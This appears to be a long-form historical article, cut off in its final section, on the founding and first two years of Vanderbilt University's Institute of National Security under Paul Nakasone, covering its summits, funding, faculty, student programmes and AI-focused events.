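# The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security: Founding and Early History

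## How the institute was founded, 2023 to 2024

The Vanderbilt Institute of National Security is a research and teaching body at Vanderbilt, a private university in Nashville, Tennessee. It opened in September 2024 under Paul Nakasone, a retired four-star Army general who had run the National Security Agency and US Cyber Command until early that year. The university has set it four tasks, or "pillars": to educate, innovate, convene and advise. Vanderbilt's *The Future of National Security Starts Here* gives the goal as becoming "the most trusted university ecosystem for national security solutions."

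Axios' *Vanderbilt Institute of National Security launches fall lecture series* (2025) reports that administrators wanted the institute to rival the centres at Harvard, Georgetown and Stanford. This was ambitious for a newcomer, because those centres had a head start of decades and Vanderbilt would have to work harder for its connections in Washington. Axios cited Nakasone's stature as one source of the effort's credibility, so how the Tennessee university came to hire him is a large part of the institute's founding story.

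Vanderbilt's news office wrote most of what is on record about the founding, and later edited some of its pages. A Nashville business site, the student newspaper and the cybersecurity news outlet The Record provide some check on its account. The dates in these sources do not always agree.

### The two organisations Nakasone had led

The National Security Agency (NSA) is the part of the US Defense Department that intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's systems from foreign spies. The Center for Presidential Transition's *Federal Position Descriptions* places both jobs under cryptology, the making and breaking of codes.

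US Cyber Command is a military command that defends the Defense Department's networks, carries out operations in computer networks for other commanders, and defends the country against cyberattack. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025), Robert Gates, then defense secretary, ordered its creation in June 2009, and it became fully operational in 2010. It initially reported to Strategic Command. Congress authorised its promotion to a full combatant command in 2016, and the first Trump administration ordered the change in 2017.

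Cyber Command began with people and equipment from the NSA, next door at Fort Meade in Maryland, and one officer led both, an arrangement known as the "dual hat". It was expected to be temporary, according to DefenseScoop's *Trump's cyber chief pick tells lawmakers he'll assess efficacy of Cybercom-NSA dual-hat* (2026), but no administration has ended it. Supporters argue that spying on a foreign network and attacking it require much of the same knowledge, and that a single chief can quickly decide which to do. Timothy Haugh, the Air Force general who succeeded Nakasone, told senators in 2023 that one leader gives "greater speed and agility", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Nominee to Lead NSA and CYBERCOM*. Critics say that the two jobs give one person too much power, and that open military operations conflict with the secrecy the NSA depends on.

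Nakasone took the first side. He said a review under the Biden administration had found "substantial benefits" in the arrangement, according to The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader*. Officials in the second Trump administration considered a split but shelved it in 2025, estimating that separating the organisations would take up to three years and putting them back together another three. In September 2026 another Army general, Joshua Rudd, held both posts, according to Matishak's *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* (2026).

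According to Vanderbilt University's *2023 Speakers*, Nakasone led Army Cyber Command, which supplies soldiers to Cyber Command, from October 2016 to April 2018, and took over Cyber Command itself and the National Security Agency in May 2018. He left early in 2024. Haugh held both jobs by 29 February, when Vanderbilt University published *Gen. Timothy D. Haugh to deliver opening keynote address* (2024). Because of the dual hat, Vanderbilt could hire someone who had led both an intelligence agency and a military command.

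### The summit

Nakasone's public connection with Vanderbilt goes back to the university's first Summit on Modern Conflict and Emerging Threats, held on 4 and 5 May 2022. The summit brought military and intelligence officials to campus to meet academics, journalists and executives. According to Venture Nashville's *Vanderbilt's 2024 Summit to extend scrutiny of global competition* (2023), the main force behind the series seems to have been Daniel Diermeier, the chancellor and head of the university, and Brett Goldstein, a special adviser to him. The two had earlier worked together at the University of Chicago.

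At that first meeting, Nakasone, who was still serving in the military, disclosed for the first time what the United States was doing to keep foreign powers from meddling in the 2022 midterm elections, according to Vanderbilt University's *Cyber defense leaders address growing security challenges* (2022). Diermeier also announced a university-wide initiative on the future of conflict, beginning with a faculty committee to advise on speeding up research across disciplines. The initiative appears to be the institute's earliest forerunner, though Vanderbilt did not mention it in the release announcing the institute's opening two years later.

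In the same release, Vanderbilt University mistakenly said the summit began in 2021. Its news office had described the May 2022 meeting as the first, and it counted the 2023, 2024 and 2025 meetings as the second, third and fourth.

Vanderbilt then gained more ties to the national security circles in which Nakasone worked. In January 2023 the university announced the arrival of Charlie Moore, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and former deputy commander of Cyber Command. The second summit, on 4 and 5 May 2023, drew about 300 people by Venture Nashville's estimate. Speakers included Jen Easterly, then director of the federal agency that protects civilian networks and infrastructure, and the CIA's deputy director of operations. The NSA's head of research spoke about why his agency needed universities.

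Nakasone closed the meeting. According to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt hosts Summit on Modern Conflict and Emerging Threats* (2023), he told the audience that some people argued the character of warfare was about to change, but "my perspective is that it already has changed." He cited the war in Ukraine, the spread of commercial technologies such as generative AI, attacks on infrastructure and the variety of parties now involved. He spoke with reporters afterwards, and The Record's *Nakasone on the military's cyber strategy, surveillance powers and 'hunt forward' missions* (2023) reports that he was watching for how Russia might use generative AI in its influence operations, which are organised and usually concealed attempts to shift opinion in a target population.

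Diermeier told Venture Nashville after the 2023 meeting that the summit was now "a destination" for people who wanted to discuss the future of conflict. He also admitted that the university had more ideas than resources, and would have to choose projects that suited its research strengths. That September his office added a companion lecture series to the summit, and former defense secretary Mark Esper gave the first talk (Vanderbilt University, *Mark T. Esper, 27th U.S. secretary of defense, delivers inaugural talk*, 2023).

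### The announcement and the appointment

According to the university, planning for an institute began in 2023 as part of Discovery Vanderbilt, the provost's research initiative, which later provided the first funding. Diermeier made the plan public on 17 April 2024, the first day of the third summit. At 8.40 that morning, Venture Nashville added a note to an old article, reporting that the chancellor had announced an "Institute for National Defense & Global Security" with embedded scholars, teaching, events and sabbaticals, and that details would follow.

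*Vanderbilt University launching Institute for National Defense & Global Security* (miltcapps, 2024) gave a fuller account on the same site the next day. The institute would start work in the autumn, with AI, cybersecurity and human performance as its first research priorities. It would advise practitioners as well as study them, and Diermeier said it was "not just an academic exercise."

The 2024 summit was about China, and its speakers included Haugh, who by then held Nakasone's old posts, and FBI director Christopher Wray. In *Key takeaways from the 2024 Summit on Modern Conflict and Emerging Threats* (2024), Vanderbilt University's news office quoted Diermeier's promise that the institute would deliver solutions "at the speed of modern conflict."

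Vanderbilt University's *Leaders gather at Vanderbilt to address national security implications of AI* (2025) dates Diermeier's announcement of the institute to the 2023 summit, but the evidence points to the 2024 summit. Venture Nashville's reports date from the days of the 2024 summit, and the university's detailed recap of the 2023 summit doesn't mention an institute. The 2025 article may give the year planning began instead of the year of the announcement.

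Three weeks after the summit, on 8 May 2024, Vanderbilt named Nakasone as founding director. He would start on 1 June and also become a research professor in the School of Engineering and a special adviser to the chancellor, according to Vanderbilt University's *Retired General Paul Nakasone named founding director of Institute of National Security*. Douglas Adams, an engineering professor and vice dean, had worked out the institute's framework with partners inside and outside the university.

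Nakasone and Diermeier explained the appointment in an interview with The Record on the sidelines of the RSA Conference, a large cybersecurity gathering in San Francisco (*Former NSA head Paul Nakasone to helm national security institute at Vanderbilt*). Nakasone said the university's belief in working across disciplines had attracted him. He had learned the value of that approach in government, where he faced the pandemic, threats to elections and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and he credited success to partnerships with universities, industry and other agencies. Diermeier said the idea of the appointment came from Nakasone's appearances at the summit. "We love working with him," he said, adding that conversations about whether the approach made sense had grown into a plan.

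Diermeier also boasted that the institute had gone from idea to reality in about six months. That would put the idea at roughly November 2023, which fits the university's statement that planning began that year. But in May 2024 the institute had only a name, a director and a framework. It would not open for another four months, and Nakasone had yet to settle its structure or long-term goals. The full period from idea to opening was closer to ten months, which is still quick for a university. Diermeier did not date the conversations with Nakasone, so it is unclear whether they began while the general was still in office.

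Nakasone promised results, telling The Record that people should expect "some type of surge on an activity", like those his old organisations had mounted against ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and in defence of elections. A surge means putting many people on one chosen problem at once. He spoke of "immediate action" and of recruiting fellows, and said he would lay out his plans for the next year or two at the opening. He did not rule out other work in the private sector, and he has since joined the board of the AI company OpenAI, as Otto mentions in *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is 'probably needed'* (2026).

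### A shorter name

When Nakasone agreed to lead the institute, it was called the Institute for National Defense and Global Security. Editors later replaced that name throughout the May 2024 release on Vanderbilt University's main news site and the write-up of the April summit, and added a note at the foot of each saying so. The original name still appears in the copy of the release on the engineering school's site and in The Record's report from the day of the appointment.

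The name probably changed within two months of the appointment. Vanderbilt University's *National Security*, a page of news items, includes one dated 8 July 2024 about an award to Nakasone, in which he is already founding director of the "Vanderbilt Institute for National Security". Editors could have altered that line later, so the July date is likely but not certain. By the week of the opening, miltcapps described the name as recently shortened. The university's notes record the change but give no reason for it. In autumn 2024 the old title was still used for an undergraduate course, National Defense and Global Security Immersion.

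### The openings in Nashville and Washington

The institute opened in Nashville on 18 September 2024, although miltcapps gave the date as 17 September and The Vanderbilt Hustler, the student newspaper, gave it as 19 September. The university announced the launch on the 18th, and a photo caption in The Record's *Nakasone on his new gig at Vanderbilt* (2024), by a reporter who had travelled to Nashville, has the same date. The university later counted 33 days from the Nashville launch to an event on 21 October, which also gives the 18th. Some of the wider confusion arose because Vanderbilt used "launch" for the announcement in May, the opening in September and the Washington event in October.

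Diermeier opened the Nashville event by asking how to prepare a new generation for shared threats, from cybercrime to nuclear proliferation. Nakasone then argued that national security now meant more than guarding borders, and listed what he called "borderless threats": cyberattacks, terrorism, pandemics, climate change and fentanyl. He said he had come to Vanderbilt to develop leaders and help solve the country's "wicked problems". A discussion followed with Morgan Ortagus, a former State Department spokesperson, and Michael Gilday, a retired admiral. Gilday presented the distance from the capital as an advantage, saying that in Nashville "your view of what's going on in Washington is less filtered."

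Adams told The Vanderbilt Hustler, the student newspaper, that he wanted future secretaries of defense and homeland security to be Vanderbilt graduates. Statements that day included more aims like this than specific plans, which Nakasone had promised in May. The university's release stressed AI, cybersecurity and intelligence and described earlier faculty projects for the military, including an exoskeleton that helps soldiers lift heavy loads. Neither the release nor the Hustler's account of the speeches identified a single problem for a surge. In April 2025, ransomware returned as one of the subjects of the Wicked Problems Lab, the institute's new applied research group.

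The institute presented itself in Washington on 21 October 2024. By the university's count, more than 450 guests attended, including political figures, alumni, faculty and students. The main speaker was Mark Milley, a retired Army general and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior post in the US armed forces. According to Vanderbilt University's *Retired Gen. Mark Milley calls on a new generation*, he argued that war was going through its most fundamental change in history. He attributed this to competition among several world powers, fighting that would move into cities, and the use of robotics, AI, cyberweapons and propaganda on social media.

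Nakasone gave the 33 days since the Nashville opening as his own example. During that time, pagers and phones had exploded in the Middle East, Iranian hackers had disrupted US presidential campaigns, and news had broken of a foreign cyberattack on American telecommunications companies. The presidential election was two weeks away, and neither general took a side when asked how its outcome might change security policy. Milley said the choice was between continuing the global role the United States had played since the Second World War and a "neo-isolationist" turn, and he called both traditions legitimate. Nakasone expected the winner to face a surprise on the scale of the pandemic.

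## Mission, place in the university, faculty and funding

Diermeier described the institute's four pillars at the close of the April 2024 summit, five months before the institute opened. Vanderbilt University published them in full in May, when it announced Nakasone's appointment. The institute's website still listed all four in late 2026, but by then the university was describing them from a student's point of view.

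| Pillar | May 2024 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Innovate | Work with government, the military and companies on solutions | Involve students in research alongside security professionals |
| Educate | Teach both students and people already working in national security | Offer students practical learning across disciplines |
| Convene | Bring officials and practitioners together to explore new problems | Give students access to leaders in government, the military and industry |
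| Advise | Counsel security leaders on classified and unclassified projects | Connect students with mentors and career opportunities |

The meaning of "advise" changed the most. In May 2024, it meant that Vanderbilt's faculty and students would advise national security leaders. By the September opening, the university used the word to mean supplying "tools and insights" to security agencies, and it no longer mentioned classified projects. On the current site, the word refers to advising students.

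The institute's work may have changed less than the descriptions of it. Vanderbilt University addresses the new descriptions to "students ready to lead", so they are partly recruitment material. The mission statement on the same page still includes advising, and the institute still writes for officials. In September 2026 it published a white paper calling for a field guide to help defence agencies test and deploy AI, according to the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's *News*.

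The website doesn't mention classified advice, but this proves little because such advice would leave few public traces. It would, however, fit poorly with what Diermeier also told the April summit, as reported by miltcapps, that people who took part in the institute's work had to remember that "it matters that we speak openly".

AI and cybersecurity remained research priorities, but by September the university was emphasizing intelligence instead of human performance, which in a military setting means keeping soldiers strong, alert and uninjured. But two of the three past projects it cited were about soldiers' bodies.

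Its list of threats was far longer. The launch release added the rise of China and growing authoritarianism to the "borderless threats" in Nakasone's speech. Krishnendu Roy, the dean of engineering, also named energy, food and water among Vanderbilt's areas of expertise. Together, these topics are a reasonable account of what people now mean by national security, but they are too broad to be a research plan for a new institute.

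### An institute inside the engineering school

The institute belongs to the School of Engineering. According to The Vanderbilt Hustler, Diermeier said at the opening that the school would lead it in partnership with the College of Arts and Science and Peabody College, which specialises in education. The university also promised every other school a role.

Douglas Adams, who designed the institute's framework, became its executive director under Nakasone. Adams studies how machines and materials withstand stress, and earlier co-directed a 20,000-square-foot laboratory for testing engineered systems in realistic conditions, according to Vanderbilt University's *Institute of National Security*. Nakasone's professorship is also in engineering.

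Vanderbilt University's "about" page for the institute lists nine staff, including two research engineers and a research assistant. It also lists seven members of an advisory and leadership council, 12 affiliated faculty and four distinguished visiting faculty. The visiting faculty include Charlie Moore, formerly of Cyber Command, and Brett Goldstein, who helped start the summit.

Most of the Vanderbilt academics are engineers. Grouped by main post, the 19 people on the council and the affiliated list divide as follows:

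| Field | Council | Affiliated faculty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering and computing | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Medicine and pharmacology | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Political science | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Education | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Business | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In May 2024 the university said the institute would also draw on law, nursing and the humanities, but nobody on either list has a post in those fields. Law is the most surprising gap, because Diermeier named it at the launch, along with computer science and engineering, as one of the "diverse lenses" the work required. The university also called the institute the first in its field to combine so many disciplines, but did not compare it with any other.

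The lists are incomplete. Holly Tucker, a professor of French, is on neither, but she was leading the institute's undergraduate course on AI and cybersecurity in autumn 2024, according to The Vanderbilt Hustler. The people listed also match the threats unevenly. Erin Calipari, who directs Vanderbilt's addiction research centre, is an obvious choice for work on fentanyl, but no one's title mentions climate or infectious disease.

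### Research that came before the institute

Vanderbilt's recent work with soldiers began in 2019, when it became the first university to sign an educational partnership agreement with Army Futures Command, the part of the Army responsible for modernisation. In 2020 the university paid for a "Soldier-inspired Innovation Incubator" under Adams, according to Vanderbilt University's *$1.2 million Pathfinder Project award expands VU-Army partnership* (2021). It brought engineers together with specialists in medicine, education and management to work directly with soldiers. When the university presented the institute's method four years later, it was much the same.

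Most of the resulting projects received funding from Pathfinder, an Army programme that Congress initiated to pair soldiers with university researchers. When the institute opened, Vanderbilt University cited three as successfully completed. All three began before the institute was announced, and other accounts suggest that not all of them were finished.

In 2021 Pathfinder gave $1.2 million for a year's work on an exosuit that takes strain off the back during lifting. Karl Zelik, a mechanical engineer, and soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division at Fort Campbell, on the Kentucky-Tennessee border, adapted an industrial design into a three-pound suit with no motor, made mostly of fabric and elastic material. More than 100 soldiers tried prototypes at three posts.

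According to the U.S. Army's *Army, academia collaborate on exoskeleton to reduce Soldier injuries* (2022), the suit cut the stress on soldiers' backs by more than 100 pounds, and most soldiers' endurance rose by over 60 per cent. In a survey after field tests, 90 per cent thought it helped them do their jobs. These are good results for a prototype, but they come from the programme's sponsor, and it would take longer to find out whether the suit prevents injuries. HeroWear, a Nashville company, developed the suit commercially. The university says it was in use at Fort Campbell and other Army bases by September 2024.

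Advanced Dynamic Spectrum Reconnaissance is a radio-spectrum device that uses AI to help Army wireless networks detect and avoid jamming. It also reduces the radio emissions that an enemy could use to find troops. Vandiver (2023), in the military newspaper Stars and Stripes, linked the need for it to the war in Ukraine, where Russian soldiers had exposed their positions by using mobile phones.

Vanderbilt researchers first developed the technology for two competitions run by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. They began refining it with the 101st Airborne in 2021, according to the U.S. Army's *Soldiers testing new AI-driven technology Europe* (2023), and soldiers tried it in West Virginia, Romania and Germany. In September 2024 the university called it "operational globally". That seems to overstate its use, since the 2023 reports describe exercises and experiments on two continents,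 but the Army may have adopted it more widely by then.

Crews of special operations aircraft can have blurred vision, poor balance and forgetfulness after training that exposes them to vibration and repeated weapons fire. In 2022, Pathfinder gave seed money to Adams and Tonia Rex, a professor of ophthalmology, to measure these forces and find ways to reduce them (Somers, 2022, *Army Futures Command awards Pathfinder seed funding*). They built an artificial head with sensors in the brain and along the path of the optic nerve, and used an aircraft to build a test facility in the laboratory.

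Rex's team examined crew members after at least 48 hours of rest and again within a day of training. Many of the symptoms seemed to fade. But Rex explained in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *Researchers simulate battlefield blast exposures to reduce impact on soldiers* (2025) that everyone in the group had already served elsewhere in the military, so she had no baseline from people without earlier exposure. At the launch, the university had said that the pair's vibration-reducing technology had already been tested in Black Hawk helicopters. Five months later, the medical centre still described the research as under way.

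The institute inherited these projects mainly through the people who worked on them. Rex is on its council with Adam Jay Harrison, who worked on the radio device. Peter Volgyesi, a colleague of Harrison's, and Zelik are affiliated faculty. A 2024 partnership between Vanderbilt and Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a federal research centre in eastern Tennessee, concerns trustworthy AI for the military.

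Vanderbilt also does defence research outside the Institute of National Security. It received $23.2 million from the Defense Department in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the university's *Department of Defense Funding at Vanderbilt*. Its Institute for Software Integrated Systems, founded in 1998, has received more than $243 million in federal money, about 60 per cent of it from the Defense Department. The NSA, Nakasone's former agency, is one of that institute's main sponsors and has worked with it on the science of computer security since 2012, well before Vanderbilt hired him.

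### Money

The institute's first money came from Discovery Vanderbilt, which began in October 2022. Vanderbilt University promised more than $50 million in the first year, to be spread across all its schools. Its uses included new research centres, grant applications, student research and help for start-ups. The total commitment was $80 million, according to Vanderbilt University's *Discovery Vanderbilt Sends Research Soaring* (2024). Neither these announcements nor the launch release gives an amount for the institute.

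The university's claims for the initiative need checking. In the 2024 article, Vanderbilt credited Discovery Vanderbilt with launching HeroWear, but it had described HeroWear as a leading maker of exosuits in August 2021, more than a year before the initiative existed.

The largest known sum is a $10 million gift from Laurel and Cliff Asness, Vanderbilt parents from Greenwich, Connecticut. They gave it on 25 September 2025, along with $1.25 million for the university's Frist Center for Autism and Innovation. In return, the university named the summit after them.

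Vanderbilt University's *$11.25M Gift Will Propel Efforts in National Security Research and Neurodiverse Innovation* is much more specific about the smaller sum, which pays for an instructor, graduate fellowships and interns. Nakasone said only that the $10 million would help the institute expand its work in educating, innovating and convening, and did not mention advising. Adams told The Vanderbilt Hustler that the gift had already raised the institute's national visibility and credibility and built "momentum across campus".

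The institute has since received a two-year, $2.5 million grant from the William & Flora Hewlett Foundation, mainly for research on AI propaganda, according to The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Institute of National Security awarded $2.5 million grant* (2026). The two awards total $12.5 million, a little over half of what the university received from the Defense Department in the 2023 fiscal year.

A second $10 million gift, announced in October 2026, came from Thomas Walters, an engineering graduate, to set up a fund for developing defence technology and getting it into use. Vanderbilt University's *Gift Announcements* lists the fund under the School of Engineering and does not mention the institute in its summary. The institute is part of that school and could well benefit, but the gift should not be counted as institute funding without clearer evidence.

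### The comparison with older centres

Administrators told Axios that cooperation between Vanderbilt's strongest programmes could set the institute apart from Harvard, Georgetown and Stanford. The faculty list only partly supports this claim. Vanderbilt has engineers and medical researchers who test equipment with soldiers, a strength it built before the institute opened. The list includes far fewer people in politics and none in law, both central to advising governments on policy.

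Axios credited the institute with progress in its first year, including national press coverage of its research and a summit that drew elected officials and AI executives. Small Wars Journal, which covers military affairs, was more favorable in 2026. It called the Nashville location "more than a branding exercise" and described Nakasone's project as a bet that the city could host harder and less polished discussions than Washington does.

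On either assessment, the older centres still have a head start. Many of the institute's ties to Washington seem to depend on people who recently left senior posts, above all Nakasone, and such ties weaken as successors take over. A long-established centre can also rely on former students and staff throughout the government. Adams hopes to build a similar network, but after two years the institute's first students have barely begun their careers.

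### Criticism of military ties, and neutrality

The clearest campus opposition to military ties came before the institute opened and targeted the university as a whole. MTSU Sidelines (2024), a student newspaper at a nearby university, reported that the Vanderbilt Divest Coalition, a student group, called for "divestment from militarism" and from Israel's occupation of Palestinian territory. The coalition wanted the university to disclose its investments and sell its holdings in companies the group considered complicit in Israel's conduct.

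The coalition represented nearly 1,000 students and 18 student organisations, according to Duke Law's *Vanderbilt University protests*. In March 2024 it sought a vote on barring student government money from going to companies that the movement to boycott Israel had named. The university removed the proposal. Diermeier said endorsing the boycott would cost Vanderbilt its state contracts and damage its "institutional neutrality", according to Jewish Journal's *Pro-Palestinian Protesters Arrested, Suspended After Holding Sit-In at Vanderbilt Building*.

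Institutional neutrality is the principle that a university should not take official positions on political questions outside its own affairs, so that its students and scholars are free to argue about them. The institute names this principle as one of its foundations, and Adams said it had appealed to the Asnesses.

The principle has some force as a reply to the divestment campaign, because the students were asking the university to take a position. It is a weaker answer to anyone who objects to military research itself, because the university created the institute to help the US government and military, and a critic could fairly call that a position too.

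Supporters argue more directly that the work is useful. Rex described the blast research as a way to give back to people who risk their lives for the country. *The New Front*, a student article in Vanderbilt Political Review, argued that contracts between government and industry expire and priorities shift with each administration, so universities should find a role in national security that companies cannot fill.

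The war with Iran made the institute's closeness to the military obvious. When US and Israeli forces began sustained attacks on 28 February 2026, General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, was already due to give the main speech at that April's summit. Two days later, the institute said it had "no plans to change plans" (Capps, 2026, *No changes planned in VU Summit on Modern Conflict & Emerging Threats*). Hosting a serving general in wartime is compatible with the university's definition of neutrality, provided that critics of the war can speak on campus as freely.

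## Student programmes and the annual summit

Vanderbilt justified the institute's teaching by pointing to a "talent crisis" in national security. In its September 2024 launch release, the university claimed that 60 per cent of people working in the field were Baby Boomers who would retire within ten years, and that only 7 per cent were under 30. It cited no source for either figure. The first is hard to believe, and the second probably applies to a different group of people.

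The 7 per cent figure fits the federal workforce as a whole. Kupor (2025), who heads the government's personnel office, gave the same share for all federal employees in *Making Government Cool Again* and put the share outside government at about 22 per cent. Federal News Network's *Tim McManus, Partnership for Public Service* (2014) used the 7 per cent figure a decade before the institute opened. The shortage of young employees is therefore government-wide, not specific to national security.

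As for the university's 60 per cent figure, even the youngest Baby Boomers turned 60 in 2024, and by Kupor's count only 44 per cent of federal employees are over 50. While Nakasone was still running the NSA, Clark (2023), in *NSA focuses on talent as pace of technology quickens*, quoted him as saying that millennials and Generation Z made up more than half of its staff. Baby Boomers had made up 70 per cent ten years earlier, so the university's figure is closer to the NSA of the mid-2010s than to the one Nakasone left.

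In 2024 Nakasone also told reporters that the intelligence agencies had 16 times as many people over 50 as under 30, according to ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with security clearances. That ratio can't apply to a workforce in which 7 per cent are under 30, because the over-50s would then make up 112 per cent of it. Kupor's figures give a ratio of about six to one.

The evidence of a shortage is better for technical jobs. Axios reported that federal agencies had struggled to fill them, and quoted a Biden administration official's estimate of about half a million open cybersecurity positions across the country. Slow hiring is part of the problem. Nakasone told reporters that young people did want to serve, but that security clearances took too long and that it was almost impossible to bring back anyone who had left for a company. A university can do little about clearances or rehiring,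 but it can do more about the mix of skills students learn. Nakasone said he wanted "coders who understand policy, and policy-makers who can code."

### The immersion course and the hacker conferences

Teaching began before the institute opened. In spring 2024 Holly Tucker, a professor of French, led a trial research programme on cybersecurity, and that autumn she started a course on AI and cybersecurity. The course is part of Immersion Vanderbilt, a degree requirement in which undergraduates work towards one large project. The institute extended it from one semester to two, according to The Record's *Nakasone on his new gig at Vanderbilt, deliberations at OpenAI* (2024).

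In the autumn, students spent their Fridays with senior people from the intelligence agencies. Vittoria Riedling, a computer science student, told The Vanderbilt Hustler that the class had already met Nakasone and Cyber Command and would meet other agencies later. The students also travelled to Washington for the institute's October event.

In the spring, eleven students did technical work on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. One group assessed what the models could do, another studied their training, and a third tested them in scenarios. Riedling compared open-source models with commercial ones to see which topics they could handle and where their answers fell short. Vanderbilt University's *How students are impacting national security policy* (2025) describes the project in progress and gives no results. The subject was well chosen because an agency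 needs to know where a model fails before relying on it. The institute returned to AI testing in its 2026 white paper.

Later cohorts moved away from AI. The autumn 2026 cohort studied what American policy could and could not change in Iran, according to the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security. The institute's *Educate* describes two cohorts planned for spring 2027. One would study the South China Sea using open-source intelligence, which is information that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as commercial satellite images. The other would study how sport influences diplomacy. These topics suit Nakasone's view that diplomacy and economics matter as much as military force, and they open the course to students who don't program, but they do much less to address the shortage of technical staff.

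Nakasone also took computer science students to DEF CON, a very large hacker conference in Las Vegas, from 8 to 11 August 2024. According to Vanderbilt University, hackers there test new technology for flaws and advise on fixing them. Nakasone told reporters at the conference that younger people needed a say in national security, according to Defense One (2024). In February 2025, students went to DistrictCon, a new hacker conference in Washington, where Nakasone gave a keynote. Vanderbilt University's *General Nakasone stresses cyber talent and radical partnerships at DistrictCon* (2025) lists sessions on reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions), security policy and geopolitics.

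### Fellows and internships

In spring 2025 the institute appointed its first five National Security Fellows. They were to mentor students, give guest lectures, contribute to research and take part in the summit, according to the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security:

- Julian Barnes, who reports on intelligence for The New York Times
- Shelly Bruce, who led Canada's signals intelligence agency from 2018 to 2022
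- Michael Gilday, the retired admiral who had spoken at the institute's opening
- Blake Hall, a Vanderbilt graduate and former Army officer who co-founded the identity-checking company ID.me
- Anne Milgram, a former head of the Drug Enforcement Administration

Milgram gave the institute some expertise on fentanyl, one of the threats on Nakasone's list. Barnes, a working reporter, can teach students a great deal about how intelligence becomes public, but is a more awkward choice because The New York Times has also covered the institute's research. Readers of that coverage should know about the connection. A second group of fellows followed in May 2026.

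At the institute's opening in 2024, Nakasone announced "25 for 2025", a goal of placing 25 Vanderbilt interns in government the next year. Government Executive's *New Vanderbilt center aims to place national security students at unexpected government agencies* (2024) reports that he wanted some of them in departments that students might overlook. He suggested the Commerce Department, which monitors the supply of semiconductors, and the State Department's bureau for cyberspace.

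By the April 2025 summit, the goal had become to place 25 undergraduates in "national security internships" every summer, a phrase that could also cover jobs at companies. Vanderbilt does not seem to have published how many students it placed in 2025 or 2026. A university would normally advertise meeting such a simple target, though the lack of figures doesn't show that the plan failed. In April 2026 Katherine Carroll, the political scientist who directs the national security major, said the institute was still "ramping up" its work on internships.

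Small Wars Journal's *Davos, Munich, Nashville* (2026) credits the institute with training hundreds of students through mentoring and leadership development. That total presumably includes people who attended short events, because the first year-long course had only 11 students.

### The minor and the major

The university opened a minor in national security on 8 August 2025. Twenty students had declared it by the official launch on 16 September, according to the institute's *Vanderbilt Launches “Studying National Security” to Prepare the Next Generation of Leaders*. The university does not appear to have released a later count.

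A major followed quickly. The political science department announced it in spring 2026, and students could declare it from that autumn. Carroll linked it directly to Nakasone's time in government, when "he could not find the workforce that he needed", as The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Department of Political Science, Vanderbilt Institute of National Security announce new national security major* (2026) reports. Vanderbilt University's *National Security Major and Minor* sets out the requirements in credit hours, with most courses worth three:

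| Part of the programme | Minor | Major |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory and core courses | 3 | 12 |
| Technical or analytical skills | 6 | 12 |
| Electives | 9 | 12 |
| Final-year research project | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 18 | 39 |

Students in the major all study international politics, strategy and national security policy. For the skills portion, they choose either analytics, which covers statistics and game theory (the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do), or technology, where they study either computing or engineering. Those on the computing path take four computer science courses, ending with algorithms. The programme is a serious attempt to train the policy-minded coders Nakasone wanted.

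The electives reflect the institute's broad idea of national security. They include courses on pandemics, drug trafficking and the economics of plunder, as well as two in law, a field missing from the institute's faculty lists. The institute made artificial intelligence and cybersecurity priorities, but no course listed for the major or the minor has either term in its title. There is a case for this, since statistics and programming will remain useful longer than any particular AI system, but students who want to study AI itself will have to do so elsewhere in the university.

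The other planned qualifications have moved more slowly. In April 2025 Vanderbilt said it was developing a master's degree and executive education (short courses for people in senior jobs). The institute's teaching page for late 2026 lists no master's degree. Executive education had progressed to a six-hour "sampler" on the day before the 2026 summit, according to Vanderbilt's programme.

### The 2025 summit and AI

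The summit of 10 and 11 April 2025 was the first under the institute's name and the first to fill its venue. Vanderbilt University's *Sam Altman to open Vanderbilt Summit on Modern Conflict and Emerging Threats* (2025) had announced the theme, "AI and the Future of National Security", that February. The Vanderbilt Hustler's *Fourth annual Summit on Modern Conflict and Emerging Threats focuses on AI* (2025) reported more than 20 panellists from intelligence, the military and business.

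Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opened the meeting by video in conversation with Nakasone. He argued that the United States should lead in AI, and that supporting the country and its allies was central to OpenAI's mission and "not some side quest." He also expected AI agents to be able to complete whole tasks and write software. According to Investing.com's *Altman on AGI* (2025), he compared AI to a co-worker who starts at the level of an intern and improves every quarter.

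Lakshmi Raman, who directed the CIA's Office of Artificial Intelligence, gave a keynote on the second day. Raman's presence showed that the summit could still attract serving intelligence officials after Nakasone had left government. Vanderbilt University published a long account of the meeting but did not report what Raman said.

The same account describes two panels that addressed human oversight of AI. One, on cybersecurity, discussed who is accountable when automated systems attack or defend networks with little human involvement. Its members included Jeff Moss, the founder of DEF CON, and Thompson Paine of the AI company Anthropic. The other considered AI in medicine, where it could improve diagnosis but also put patients' data at risk. Speakers on both panels insisted that people must keep exercising judgement over any AI system and remain responsible for it.

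Hardly anyone at such a meeting would dispute that, but it is hard to apply in practice, because a person who has seconds to approve a machine's recommendation may be only nominally in charge. The university's account doesn't explain how the panellists would deal with this, or whether they disagreed.

The question is most serious for weapons, and the panel that came closest to covering them was "AI and the Changing Character of Conflict". Three of its four panellists worked for the defence companies Saab, Leidos and Anduril, and the fourth was a Washington Post reporter, according to the programme from Vanderbilt University (2025). Executives know what their products can do, but they have an interest in selling them. A specialist in the law of war would have made the panel stronger.

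### Nakasone's seat on OpenAI's board

Nakasone was an interested party when he hosted the Altman conversation. He had joined OpenAI's board in June 2024, the same month he started at Vanderbilt, and one of a board's main jobs is to supervise the chief executive.

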